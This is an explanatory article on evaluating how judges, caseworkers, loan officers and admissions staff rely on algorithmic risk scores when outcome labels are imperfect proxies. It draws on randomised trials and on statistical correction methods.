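- **Leave the declined applicants out.** The analysis then can't say anything about refusals.
- **Give them the default rate of similar borrowers.** Lenders call this reject inference, and it has the same weakness as filling in outcomes for detained defendants.
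- **See how they repaid somebody else.** Credit bureaus may show that an applicant got a loan from another lender. But this works only for people who found one, and the other loan may have had a different size or interest rate.

The New York method would avoid most of the guessing. Suppose a bank assigns applications to its officers at random. A lenient officer funds 80 out of 100 and 12 default, while a strict one funds 70 out of 100 and 10 default. If the ten loans that the tool scores as riskiest are removed from the lenient officer's 80, and five of those ten defaulted, seven defaults remain among 70 loans, three fewer than the strict officer had. This comparison doesn't require guessing whether declined applicants would have defaulted.

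Comparing lenient and strict loan officers can go wrong in two ways. Officers often specialise, so one sees farmers and another sees dentists, and their applicants aren't comparable. Officers may also set the loan terms. If the lenient officer offers lower rates, that officer's borrowers will default less for a reason unrelated to who was approved. Bail amounts create a milder version of this second problem in courts, since defendants don't owe monthly payments as borrowers do.

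The damaging results about judges may not apply to loan officers. An officer may have met the applicant and asked for more documents, and may also be paid for each loan that goes through.

### How much a poor proxy can excuse

In the New York and mid-Atlantic studies, judges did worse on missed hearings, on arrests and on arrests for violence. This is strong evidence against the idea that overrides look bad only because the labels are bad. Uneven policing can distort arrests, but it has little effect on who turns up in court. If the judges were right about some truer outcome, they must have been right about it while doing worse on all three measured outcomes.

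A simple calculation also supports this objection. Both studies compare how people released by judges and by the tool behave when the release rates are the same. Suppose that 20% of the people a judge releases go on to offend, compared with 16% of those the tool would release, and that police catch one offender in four in either group. The re-arrest rates are then 5% and 4%. Re-arrest misses three-quarters of the offenders, but it still correctly shows that the tool's group offends less.

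A proxy can reverse that order only if its errors fall unevenly between the two groups:

| | People the judge releases | People the tool would release |
|---|---|---|
| Offend | 16% | 20% |
| Share of offenders whom police arrest | 30% | 20% |
| Re-arrest rate | 4.8% | 4.0% |

Here the judge makes safer choices but gets a worse score. This could happen if the tool relies heavily on past arrests, because it would then tend to recommend jail for people from heavily policed streets and release for offenders whom police are less likely to catch. This is plausible given how much arrest rates vary between places and offences. Tess, the invented expert, similarly looked worse than her tool because the tool shared most of the proxy's errors.

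But that explanation concerns arrests and doesn't account for the missed hearings. It also doesn't explain why the New York judges did worse than a model that imitated their decisions. That model wasn't trained on outcomes, so it can hardly have done better by learning the quirks of the label. More likely, much of what influenced the judges beyond the facts in the file was noise.

The best reply to the objection concerns judges' aims. *Man and machine* reports that in the published New York study, judges tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to jail low-risk people who faced a serious one. This may be an error, with judges fixing on the most vivid fact in front of them. Or judges may have a competing aim, if they think it wrong to jail somebody for months over a petty theft. Recorded outcomes can't show which explanation is right, though the law in both cities ties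 bail to the risk of misconduct and so gives judges little basis for the second.

Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum, so it is consistent with the idea that most judges could do better. Letting an algorithm take over the decisions where judges make systematic mistakes improved results, but letting it take over all decisions was better or worse depending on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

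The other reply is that most of these judges' "private information" was a few extra lines in a written report. In the mid-Atlantic city, they generally decided from that report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. A hotline worker who has spent twenty minutes on the phone with a frightened caller has much more information, which might provide better reasons to override the prediction or just more noise to react to.

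Some results hold up better than others when the outcome changes. Judges rank defendants worse than a good tool does on every recorded outcome that anyone has tried, although the size of the gap depends a lot on the outcome. The racial pattern in Kentucky was measured without using an outcome, so a better label couldn't remove it. The verdict on Virginia's leniency towards young people is the weakest result, because it changes if youth is considered a reason for leniency.

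None of this supports judging people by how often they override. The better and worse judges in Angelova's study overrode the tool at similar rates, so a court that pressured its frequent overriders would affect judges who improved on the tool as much as judges whose overrides were no better than chance.

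## Randomised trials in working institutions

A trial can show what a court or a hotline would have done without its tool, which decision records can't, if researchers choose at random the cases in which staff see a score. The cases with and without scores then contain, on average, the same dangers and the same hidden information, so any later difference between the two groups comes from the score or from chance.

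| Setting | What the researchers randomised | Cases | What the tool predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection, Colorado | Whether a team could see the family's score | 4,681 children in 2,832 reports | Foster placement within two years |
| Child protection, Northampton County, Pennsylvania | Whether supervisors received a score | 4,752 child referrals | Probably placement outside the home within a year |
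| Bail, Dane County, Wisconsin | Whether the judge received the scores | 1,891 first hearings | Missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime |
| Admissions at a selective US university | Which of two models' scores officers saw | 19,545 applications | The university's own admission decisions |

### Fewer injuries, but no more agreement with the score

The Colorado trial has the best measure of harm. In the February 2026 version of *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe teams of about five workers that met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For families in the treatment group, a team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score summarised the family's history but left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Workers wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one. A family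 stayed in the same group if somebody reported it again.

The researchers judged success using statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries and avoidable emergencies, into a harm index. They started counting 30 days after the report so that check-ups prompted by an investigation wouldn't be counted as harm. The tool's developers had no access to these records, and whether a child goes to hospital with an injury such as a broken arm doesn't depend on a caseworker's opinion of the family.

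The intervals below come from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | −0.099 to −0.001 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | −0.071 to +0.003 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis, per child | 0.012 | −0.002 (−16%) | −0.009 to +0.005 |
| Children placed in foster care | 3.5% | +0.3 points | −1.2 to +1.7 |
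| Children reported again | 61.2% | −1.8 points | −5.7 to +2.1 |

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The interval for injuries includes the possibility of no effect, and the one for the harm index only just excludes it. The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not a way of combining them. Still, visits of all six kinds fell, and other ways of combining them gave similar results, with p-values from 0.045 to 0.10.

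Someone using only the agency's own records would have found no clear effect on placements or repeat reports. The trial was too small to settle whether placements changed, with only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change, so the result on the tool's own label was inconclusive rather than wrong.

The teams investigated about 30% of children whether the score was high or low, and this barely changed when they could see the score, so they did not get these results by following it. An earlier draft reported that the tool made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children (p = 0.098), which would have suggested that they were acting against the score. That result disappeared when the researchers removed 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group that never consulted the tool.

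Suppose an evaluator treats the 30% of children with the highest scores as cases where the tool advises an investigation. If teams investigate 30% of children at every score, they agree with the tool in 9% + 49% = 58% of cases, the rate expected by chance. They also override 70% of its advice to investigate. Both figures would be about the same for teams that couldn't see the score, so the evaluator would conclude that the tool had made no difference.

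But the teams with the tool do seem to have chosen different children to investigate. The children they chose not to investigate went on to have a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than those turned away by teams without the tool, though this result is borderline. When investigators visited a home, they found an injured child in about 11% of the cases chosen by teams with the tool, compared with 6% for teams without it. The investigators normally didn't know the score. Teams with the tool also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes.

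The racial disparity in investigations changed too. Without the tool, teams were nearly twice as likely to investigate Black children as other children, even after allowing for the score. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

Sivaraman and colleagues had objected that accept-or-reject measures miss this kind of influence, in which a score changes what people look at without bringing their decisions closer to the score. The Colorado trial is fairly good evidence that they were right. The agreement rate would have missed the effect in that trial, so a measure can miss an effect even when it needs no label.

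The clearest example is the children with the top score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate. These children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, but only 0.1 above when teams had it (p = 0.07 for the difference). Any reliance measure would count all of these decisions as overrides, but teams that had seen the score seem to have been much better at choosing which children not to investigate.

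A high score may also be a poor reason for another investigation. Of the children with the highest scores, 30% had been through an investigation in the previous year. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered how much a further investigation would help, whereas the tool estimated only risk. If so, even a perfect forecast of harm would have predicted something slightly different from what workers needed to know.

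They also estimated how the score would have done by itself. They took the control group and imagined investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores:

- Where the score and the workers agreed, they used what actually happened to the child.
- Where only the workers had investigated, they assumed that the child would have done just as well without the visit, which favours the score.
- Where only the score would have investigated, they tried a range of benefits from the visit.

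For realistic benefits, teams with the tool did slightly better than this best case for the score, but the difference could be due to chance. The claim in the paper's abstract that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is stronger than this result supports.

### When a score makes its own label come true

In the Northampton trial, unlike in Colorado, decisions moved in the direction of the risk score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave supervisors the score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, with no evidence of wider racial disparities.

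What this means for the children depends on what the score predicts. The county's hotline tool predicts whether a child will be in out-of-home care within the next year, according to *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, an article on the local news site LehighValleyNews.com. The county's director of human services put the chance at about 1% for children in the lowest risk group and 38% for those in the highest. The trial was about supervising investigations, so it may have used a different version of the tool, but out-of-home placement is the most likely target.

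If so, the score made the event it predicts more likely. Suppose that two groups each contain 100 children with top scores. Supervisors in one group can't see the scores, and 38 of the children enter care. Supervisors in the other group can see them, look harder at these families, and 46 enter care. The tool made the same forecast for both groups, but it looks more accurate in the second because supervisors acted on the scores and eight more children entered care as a result.

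The same thing can happen at the bottom of the scale. When the county demonstrated the tool, a supervisor checking a screener's decision to drop a report did not have to read the file if the score was between one and eight. A child in danger whose file nobody reads is less likely to enter care, so the low score will tend to look right.

In the extreme case, a child enters care if and only if the supervisor decides on it, so the decision and the label are the same. Advice then counts as correct whenever the supervisor follows it and wrong otherwise. Under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) and over-reliance (following wrong advice) are therefore zero for every supervisor, even one who decides by tossing a coin. Real placements usually need a judge's approval, so the label depends only partly on the supervisor's decision, but the closer the two are, the less a reliance score can show about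 the supervisor.

The effect can also grow over time. If the county retrained the tool on records from the second group, the new version would predict a 46% chance of placement for such children. Supervisors would then see a higher risk for the next family like them and might place even more children. A trial can expose this because the control group shows the placement rate without the score, but that comparison is lost once every supervisor has the tool. In Colorado, where the tool became available for all families after the trial, the estimate for placements is too imprecise to tell whether the same thing happened, as it is consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a half.

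The extra placements in Northampton may have been right, because the children with the highest scores may have been in real danger that supervisors had previously missed. The drop in later reports seems to support this, but children in foster care are no longer at home, where a neighbour might worry about them and make a report. If 60% of top-scoring children would be reported again while living at home, the rate for the whole Colorado control group, eight extra placements would prevent about five children from being reported again, even if nobody was any safer.

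Services might help a family, which could lower the number of reports, but they also bring the family into contact with more professionals who have to report their suspicions, which could raise it. The number may depend heavily on which professionals see the family. In Colorado, for example, repeat reports from the police fell by 12.5% with the tool and those from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%, although either change could be chance.

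Another reason to doubt repeat reports as a measure of success is that they needn't involve serious maltreatment, as Allegheny County's human services department notes in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The county stopped predicting them for this reason.

### A judge with and without the score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interim results from a trial in Dane County. A clerk numbered criminal cases in the order they arrived. Court staff calculated a risk assessment for every case, but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either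 cash bail or a signature bond, which means release on a written promise to return.

Staff worked out the recommendation even in cases where the judge never saw it, so we can check how often the judge's decision differed from it in those cases. The figures below come from counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which analyses slightly updated data from the same trial.

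| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision went against the advice | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| …when the advice was cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| …when the advice was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's advice in 69.9% of cases where the advice was not shown and 75.5% of cases where it was. Seeing the advice therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. An ordinary court log would contain only the right-hand column, the cases where the judge saw the advice, so the 75.5% agreement could be mistaken for heavy reliance.

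These figures also give a rough switching rate. Without seeing the advice, the judge would have disagreed with it in 30.1% of cases. Seeing it reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about 19%, net of any cases in which the judge moved away from the advice. Unlike the usual laboratory measure, this one doesn't require anyone to write down a first answer, which can itself change the decision.

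To assess whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if it fits what the person would have done on a signature bond. They can't observe this for people who got cash bail, but random assignment still lets them compare the two groups. Each group should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so if the judge releases more of these people in one group, fewer of them face needless bail there. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in needless bail using only data on the people the judge released.

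The counts for new crimes published by Imai and colleagues show how this works:

| Share of all cases | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

With the advice, the share of cases in which the judge released someone who then committed a new crime was 1.1 percentage points lower. The share in which the judge released someone who did not was 0.7 points higher, which implies that needless bail was less common by the same amount. Together, these changes reduced the rate of mistakes by about 1.7 points. Chance could easily produce such a difference, since a simple 95% interval runs from 9 points fewer mistakes to almost 6 points more. With the updated data and adjustments for people's backgrounds, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement for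 new crimes, missed court dates or violence.

The same subtraction would help with loans. Suppose a bank shows its officers a credit score for a random 1,000 of 2,000 applications, and the officers fund 700 in each group. Without the score, 70 of the borrowers default, and with it, 60 do. With the score, the officers make ten fewer bad loans and fund ten more people who repay, so they must have turned away ten fewer applicants who would have repaid. That is 20 fewer mistakes, counted without guessing how any rejected applicant would have behaved. The bank would still be judging its officers by whether borrowers default, with all the faults of that label.

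Dane County never used the score alone to decide cases, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how its recommendations would have compared with the judge's decisions. The range was narrow enough to show that the recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail for all three outcomes. For violent crime, they also had a significantly higher overall error rate. Recommendations from a language model, Llama 3, were also harsher than the judge's decisions when the researchers gave it the same facts.

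The two studies tested different things, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Angelova and her co-authors found, where about 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm. Angelova's team compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, to test which ranked defendants better. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge set it in about 25%. A rule that requires bail so much more often will almost inevitably require it of more people who don't need it, especially if the outcome is violent crime, which only about 5% of people committed. The tool may have ranked people well and still done worse than the judge because its formula's threshold for release was too strict.

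Ben-Michael and colleagues allow for this by repeating the comparison with different weights on the two kinds of mistake, so a court can find the result for the weight it thinks is right. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the judge alone does better than the score alone whenever a needless bail decision is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the judge does better even if needless bail is only about a third as bad. Below those weights the result is unclear. The score alone was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

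A reliance score based on the court's records would have been far less informative. Among the 243 people who got cash bail after the judge saw the advice, Imai and colleagues count 57 with a new crime and 16 with a new violent crime. An evaluator who treats bail as a mistake when no offence follows would call 77% of these decisions wrong using the tool's label for new crime, and 93% using its label for new violent crime. But some of those people may have committed no offence because they were in jail or stood to lose their bail money. The evaluator would also call the supposed mistake over-reliance whenever the judge had followed the tool's advice to set bail.

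These interim results cover the first year of a 30-month trial and, as Grimon and Mills point out, only one judge. Another judge might respond quite differently to the same printout.

### Two scores for the same applicant

University admissions have no agreed right answer at all. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided the need for one by asking only whether a better score makes officers more likely to admit the same applicant. They call this *algorithmic sensitivity*. If D(high) is the decision an officer would make after seeing the more favourable of two scores, and D(low) is the decision after seeing the less favourable one, with admission counted as 1 and rejection as 0, then:

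**Algorithmic sensitivity = average of D(high) − D(low)**

A value of 0.10 means that showing the better score raises the chance of admission by 10 percentage points. A value near zero means that it makes little difference which score people see. The measure can be calculated without a label or a first answer.

The researchers trained two models in the same way, one on a single year of past admissions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they placed 73% of applicants in different bands on a ten-band scale. For each application, a random draw determined which model's band the officers saw. Neither band was known to be the wrong one, so the trial avoided deliberately giving some applicants a worse score than they deserved, which would have been unethical.

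| | Applicants | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.20% | 4.48% | +0.29 points (0.48) |
| Second model gave the higher score | 7,139 | 3.71% | 4.27% | +0.56 points (0.46) |
| Both together | 14,305 | 3.96% | 4.38% | +0.42 points (0.33) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that admissions officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. This is reasonable in percentage points, since the 95% interval for the combined result runs from −0.2 to +1.1 points. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an increase of one point, which the trial can't rule out, would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

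The results by size of disagreement don't show clearly whether officers followed the scores. If they did, the effect should grow with the gap between the two scores, and it didn't do so consistently. The higher score seemed to help applicants at some gaps and hurt them at others. But for the roughly 4,000 people whose scores differed by three to six bands, the published admission rates average about 2.5% with the lower score and 3.4% with the higher one, an increase of about 1 percentage point (95% interval roughly −0.1 to +2.0).

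Applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to get in, but this does not by itself show that officers relied on the model. Both models were trained on the university's past decisions, and officers still valued much the same things. As with the unseen advice in Dane County, people's decisions can agree with a tool's output because both are based on the same facts. Without the random draw, an observer might have taken this agreement as proof of reliance.

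A reliance score based on the proxy would be meaningless here because the label is the admission decision itself, so every officer scores perfectly. This is the extreme case described above for foster placements.

Low sensitivity may mean that the officers read each file carefully and gave the score its proper weight, or that they ignored a useful signal. The trial also compares one score with another, so it can't show whether having a score at all changed anything. In Colorado, seeing the score seems to have changed which families teams worried about, although they were no more likely to investigate the children with high scores. An experiment that varied only the score shown might have missed that change.

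### Where an independent outcome was available

Only the Colorado trial measured success with records from outside the system making the decisions. Hospital visits suggested an improvement that placements, repeat reports and agreement with the score did not show. But this is one trial, in which the hospital result was borderline and the others were inconclusive. It does not show that a tool can look good by its own label while children are getting hurt, or the reverse.

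The evidence that the score helped in Northampton comes from placements and repeat reports, both of which can change without any child being safer. If we judged the two counties by how much staff acted on high scores, Northampton's supervisors would seem to have used their tool better than Colorado's teams did, but nothing in the Colorado hospital records supports that ranking.

The bail trial is harder to classify. It measured decisions by the same outcomes that the tool predicts, but one of them, missed hearings, is a better label than foster placement. The judge's decisions did not clearly improve when measured by missed hearings either, so it is less likely that the trial missed a large benefit because of a poor label.

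## Measuring reliance when the label is only a proxy

The Colorado researchers could link children to hospital records, but most institutions have only the proxy their tool predicts. These institutions can still work out how wrong their reliance scores might be, and they can learn more about the true outcome in several ways. All of these methods need assumptions that are hard to check.

### Correcting the rates for an assumed gap

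The formulas for measured under-reliance and over-reliance can be solved for the true rates, given p and q (the shares of wrong labels among advice that matches the proxy and advice that doesn't). Nobody knows p or q, so the simplest approach is to assume that both equal the overall gap, g, and try different values. This means that the label is wrong equally often whether or not the advice matches it. If U and O are the measured rates, then:

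**True under-reliance = [(1 − g)U − g(1 − O)] / (1 − 2g)**

**True over-reliance = [(1 − g)O − g(1 − U)] / (1 − 2g)**

Suppose an evaluator measures 22% under-reliance and 42% over-reliance, as with Tess. The formulas become (0.22 − 0.8g)/(1 − 2g) and (0.42 − 1.2g)/(1 − 2g).

| Assumed gap | True under-reliance | True over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 42% |
| 10% | 17.5% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% |
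| 27.5% | 0% | 20% |

A gap above 27.5% would make under-reliance negative, which is impossible (assuming the label is right more often than wrong). So an evaluator who knows nothing about the gap can conclude only that true under-reliance is between zero and 22%.

The correction also magnifies chance error. With Tess's 1,000 cases, the 95% interval extends about 3 points either side of the measured 22%. After correcting for a gap of 20%, it extends about 4.5 points either side of the corrected 10%.

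Which cases have wrong labels matters even more. The next table keeps the gap at 10% and again assumes that the advice matches the label in 80% of cases.

| Where the wrong labels fall | True under-reliance | True over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often in both groups | 17.5% | 37.5% |
| Only where the advice matches the label | 16.9% | 42% |
| Only where the advice differs from the label | 22% | 6% |

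Under-reliance stays between 17% and 22%, but over-reliance could range from 6% to 42%. A tool trained on a proxy tends to learn the proxy's mistakes, so the second row is probably more realistic than the third.

Paul learned to predict the record, and his measured rates were 10% and 30%. With a gap of 20%, the correction gives him an under-reliance rate of −10%. A rate can't be negative, so if the gap really is 20%, one of the assumptions must be false. Here the false assumption is that people's overrides depend only on whether the advice is truly right. Paul overrides advice based on whether it matches the record.

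A false assumption doesn't always produce such an obvious warning. If the gap were 10%, the correction would give Paul believable rates of 2.5% and 22.5%, but his true rates would be about 12% and 48%.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis, ideally one that covers several biases at once. The version here covers only measurement error, not missing outcomes or decisions that change outcomes.

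### What a perfect prediction would leave out

Before estimating a gap, it helps to know what kind of gap to look for. The Oracle Test comes from Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, which describes the early years of the Allegheny tool. They list four kinds of concern that would remain even if a tool predicted foster placement perfectly:

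- Placement may be a poor stand-in for severe maltreatment, and a poorer one for some groups than for others.
- The decision may involve considerations other than the risk of placement.
- Staff may need to know why a placement will happen.
- Knowing that a placement will happen doesn't tell anyone whether help could prevent it.

To run the test, an agency should first write down exactly what its tool predicts. The Allegheny model estimates the chance of placement within two years *if the hotline investigates*. If a child is in danger now, but a visit would bring enough help for the child to stay at home safely, a perfectly accurate version of the tool would give the family a low score, even though the hotline should visit them.

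The test is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how large a problem is, and people can disagree about how much the remaining concerns matter. Chouldechova and her co-authors helped build the tool and raised the first concern themselves, but still called placement a good proxy for severe maltreatment.

### Scoring against several outcomes

Testing a model against outcomes that it wasn't trained to predict is what Guerdan and colleagues call "outcome cross-validation". An evaluator can do the same with people's decisions:

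1. Ask people who know the field which recorded events are reasonable signs of the true outcome. For child welfare, these might include placement, a finding of abuse, a repeat report and a hospital visit.
2. Include at least one event recorded by an outside organisation.
3. Add one that should be unrelated, like the cancer check on the Allegheny tool.
4. Score the same decisions against each event, and see which conclusions hold.

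Comparing people or designs on the same outcome is better than comparing rates across outcomes, because the rates depend on how common each event is. If the tool gives low-risk advice on 1,000 families and only ten children later go to hospital with an injury, the over-reliance rate for that advice depends on ten decisions, so each decision changes it by 10 percentage points.

Several outcomes can also share the same fault. Re-arrest, re-arrest for violence and reconviction all usually require the police to catch someone, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Outcomes that the staff decide are worse. The Allegheny developers chose to predict placement partly because call screeners don't make placement decisions. They worried that if the tool predicted findings of abuse, workers might make such findings because the score led them to expect abuse.

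Guerdan and colleagues also want evaluators to look at the decision process as well as the outcomes, including how people weigh the relevant factors and whether they follow fair procedures. An agency can assess the process soon after a decision, but a fair and careful process can still lead to a wrong decision.

### Reviewing decisions and recording reasons

Experts can judge some cases directly. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 families as low risk. Workers follow the rating for 900 and override it for 100. A panel reviews 50 cases from each group and decides whether an investigation was justified.

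| | Cases | Reviewed | Panel says investigate | Estimate for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers overrode the advice | 100 | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| Workers followed the advice | 900 | 50 | 5 | 90 |

On these figures, workers wrongly rejected good advice 30 times and correctly followed it 810 times, so under-reliance is 30 in 840, or 3.6%. They followed bad advice 90 times and rejected it 70 times, so over-reliance is 90 in 160, or 56%. A panel that reviewed only overrides would have found 70% of them sound but missed the 90 families the workers should have investigated.

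Small samples make these estimates rough. Finding five cases in 50 is consistent with a true number of about 40 to 190 among the 900 families, so over-reliance could be anywhere from 36% to 73%.

Reviewers should see what the worker knew at the time, including any recording of the call. They should not see the score, the worker's decision or what happened later, since any of these could sway them. At least two reviewers should judge each case independently, so the agency can measure how often they disagree.

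A panel's verdicts are also a proxy. Reviewers may share the workers' prejudices, not know about something the worker noticed, or disagree with one another, as the knee X-ray panel did. But even an imperfect panel can help with the correction described earlier, because comparing its verdicts with the original proxy gives estimates of p and q. The panel's verdicts can also show whether people's overrides match the truth or the record.

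Some researchers build expert agreement into the label. In one method that Guerdan and colleagues describe, the label is the experts' decision when experts consistently agree, and the recorded outcome otherwise. This may help train a model, but it is risky for scoring reliance, because an override that nearly every worker would make becomes correct by definition.

A panel can judge whether a decision was sound, but it can't tell why the worker made it. When making the decision, the worker could record on a form whether the tool predicted the wrong thing, lacked a fact, or left out another aim. If a fact was missing, the worker should name it so that someone can check it later.

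If workers must explain overrides on a form, they may give the reason their manager wants to hear, or follow the tool to avoid the paperwork. The latter could easily happen in Allegheny, where workers found writing such notes tedious. An agency could reduce this problem by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the worker overrode the tool.

Allegheny already had part of this information by 2018. Workers rated each child's risk and safety on three-point scales before seeing the score, so researchers can compare those ratings with the final decision. Chouldechova and colleagues found that screening decisions matched the ratings much more closely than they matched the score, and that the ratings had no clear association with the score. These findings are consistent with the workers' later statements that they were judging something different from what the tool predicts,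 but also with the ratings being poor.

Supervisors overrode nearly one in four mandatory screen-ins, and the rate varied by supervisor. Chouldechova and colleagues found these overrides "difficult to explain". They suggested that a new state hotline had disrupted the office's routine, or that the tool had become less accurate and the overrides were justified. A panel and a short form might have helped distinguish these explanations.

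### Inferring the truth from several proxies

*Latent class analysis* is a statistical method that estimates a hidden yes-or-no fact from several imperfect signs of it. With three signs, the steps are:

1. Count how often each of the eight combinations of yes and no occurs.
2. Assume that the signs err independently, so that once we know whether a child was harmed, one sign tells us nothing more about another.
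3. Find the rate of harm and the error rates of each sign that best fit the eight counts.
4. Calculate the probability of harm in each case, and use these probabilities in place of the label when scoring decisions.

The eight counts are just enough to estimate the seven unknowns (the rate of harm and two error rates for each of the three signs). A related method by the statisticians Hui and Walter needs only two signs, provided there are two populations with different true rates of harm and each sign has the same error rates in both.

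The independence assumption is the weak point. Suppose 200 of 1,000 families have a child who suffers serious harm. The agency suspects 100 of these families, and also 80 families where there is no harm. A finding of abuse, an offer of services and a placement all follow if and only if the agency suspects the family. The three records then agree in every case, so the model treats suspicion as harm, estimates that 18% of families have a harmed child, and rates every record as perfectly accurate. The estimated rate is close to the true 20%, but the records are wrong about 180 families, the 100 with harm that the agency didn't suspect and the 80 it wrongly suspected.

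Adding the tool's score as another sign wouldn't help, because the tool learned from the same records. A hospital visit or a survey of families would be more useful, as long as its errors have different causes from the errors in those records.

### Estimating outcomes under each decision

None of these methods fully handles decisions that change outcomes. For a hotline, the natural outcome to use is what would have happened if nobody had investigated. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) define error rates by this outcome, which they call Y⁰, instead of by the recorded outcome. They designed the method to evaluate models, but it can also be used to score people's responses to advice.

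Suppose a tool advises screening out 200 families, and workers investigate half of them anyway.

| Family's file | Families | Investigated | Left alone | Harmed, among those left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Short history | 100 | 20 | 80 | 8 |

Among the families left alone, 18 out of 100 experienced harm. This rate underestimates how often harm would occur if none of the 200 families were investigated, because workers investigated most of the families with long histories. Without an investigation, harm occurs in 50% of families with long histories and 10% of those with short ones, which averages 30% across all 200.

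At these rates, 42 of the 100 investigated families would have come to harm if left alone (half of the 80 and a tenth of the 20), so 42 overrides were sound and 58 were needless. If visits prevent two-thirds of harm, only 14 of those 42 families would have a record of harm.

| | Scored by recorded harm | Scored by estimated harm without a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 86 in 168 (51%) | 58 in 140 (41%) |
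| Over-reliance | 18 in 32 (56%) | 18 in 60 (30%) |

Real files differ in hundreds of ways, so researchers need statistical models instead of a simple table. Coston and colleagues use one model to estimate the chance that workers investigate a family with a given file, and another to estimate the chance of harm if they don't. Researchers call the method *doubly robust* because the combined estimate can still be sound if one model is wrong.

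The method depends on three assumptions. One family's investigation must not affect another family's outcome. Every kind of family must have some chance of not being investigated, so the method can't assess a worker who investigates every family. And among families with the same recorded information, the choice of whom to investigate must be unrelated to who would come to harm.

That last assumption fails if workers chose whom to investigate using information that wasn't in the file, such as the fear in a caller's voice. The method would then count many good overrides as needless. Coston and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for child welfare, where the records include details of the call and the family's history, but they acknowledge that nobody can test it.

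They also use a poor proxy, since their outcome is whether someone reports the family again within six months. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, try to correct for poor labels and the effects of decisions together. Their example is a health programme whose algorithm predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. They found that the label's errors depended on whether a patient was enrolled in the programme:

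| | Not enrolled | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without high need whom the cost label marks as high-need | 37% | 64% |
| Patients with high need whom it misses | 39% | 13% |

Closer supervision probably raised enrolled patients' costs whatever their health. If we know the two error rates, call them a and b, we can recover the true share of patients in need from the share that the label marks:

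**True share = (marked share − a) / (1 − a − b)**

If the label marks 70% of enrolled patients, the true share is 0.06/0.23, or about 26%. With the error rates for patients outside the programme, the same formula would give 138%, which is impossible. The simple correction for reliance scores has the same weakness because it uses a single gap for every case, even though a proxy could easily be wrong more often when a worker investigates.

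The error rates are usually unknown, so Guerdan, Coston and colleagues estimate them from "anchors", which are facts about the true outcome known from another source. An anchor might be that some patients have no risk, that some certainly have the condition, or that the overall rate is a particular figure. A suitable pair of anchors for each decision is enough to estimate both error rates. The method then weights the cases to account for who received which decision, and trains a model that accounts for the label's errors.

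They tested this on simulated data in which they knew the truth. The table shows how accurately each model predicted the true outcome without an intervention.

| What the model corrects for | Label misses 40% of events, no false alarms | Label wrong 20% of the time in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 55% |
| Label errors only | 62% | 60% |
| Decisions only | 51% | 75% |
| Both, with estimated error rates | 69% | 67% |
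| Both, with known error rates | 74% | 73% |
| No correction needed (trained on the truth) | 77% | 77% |

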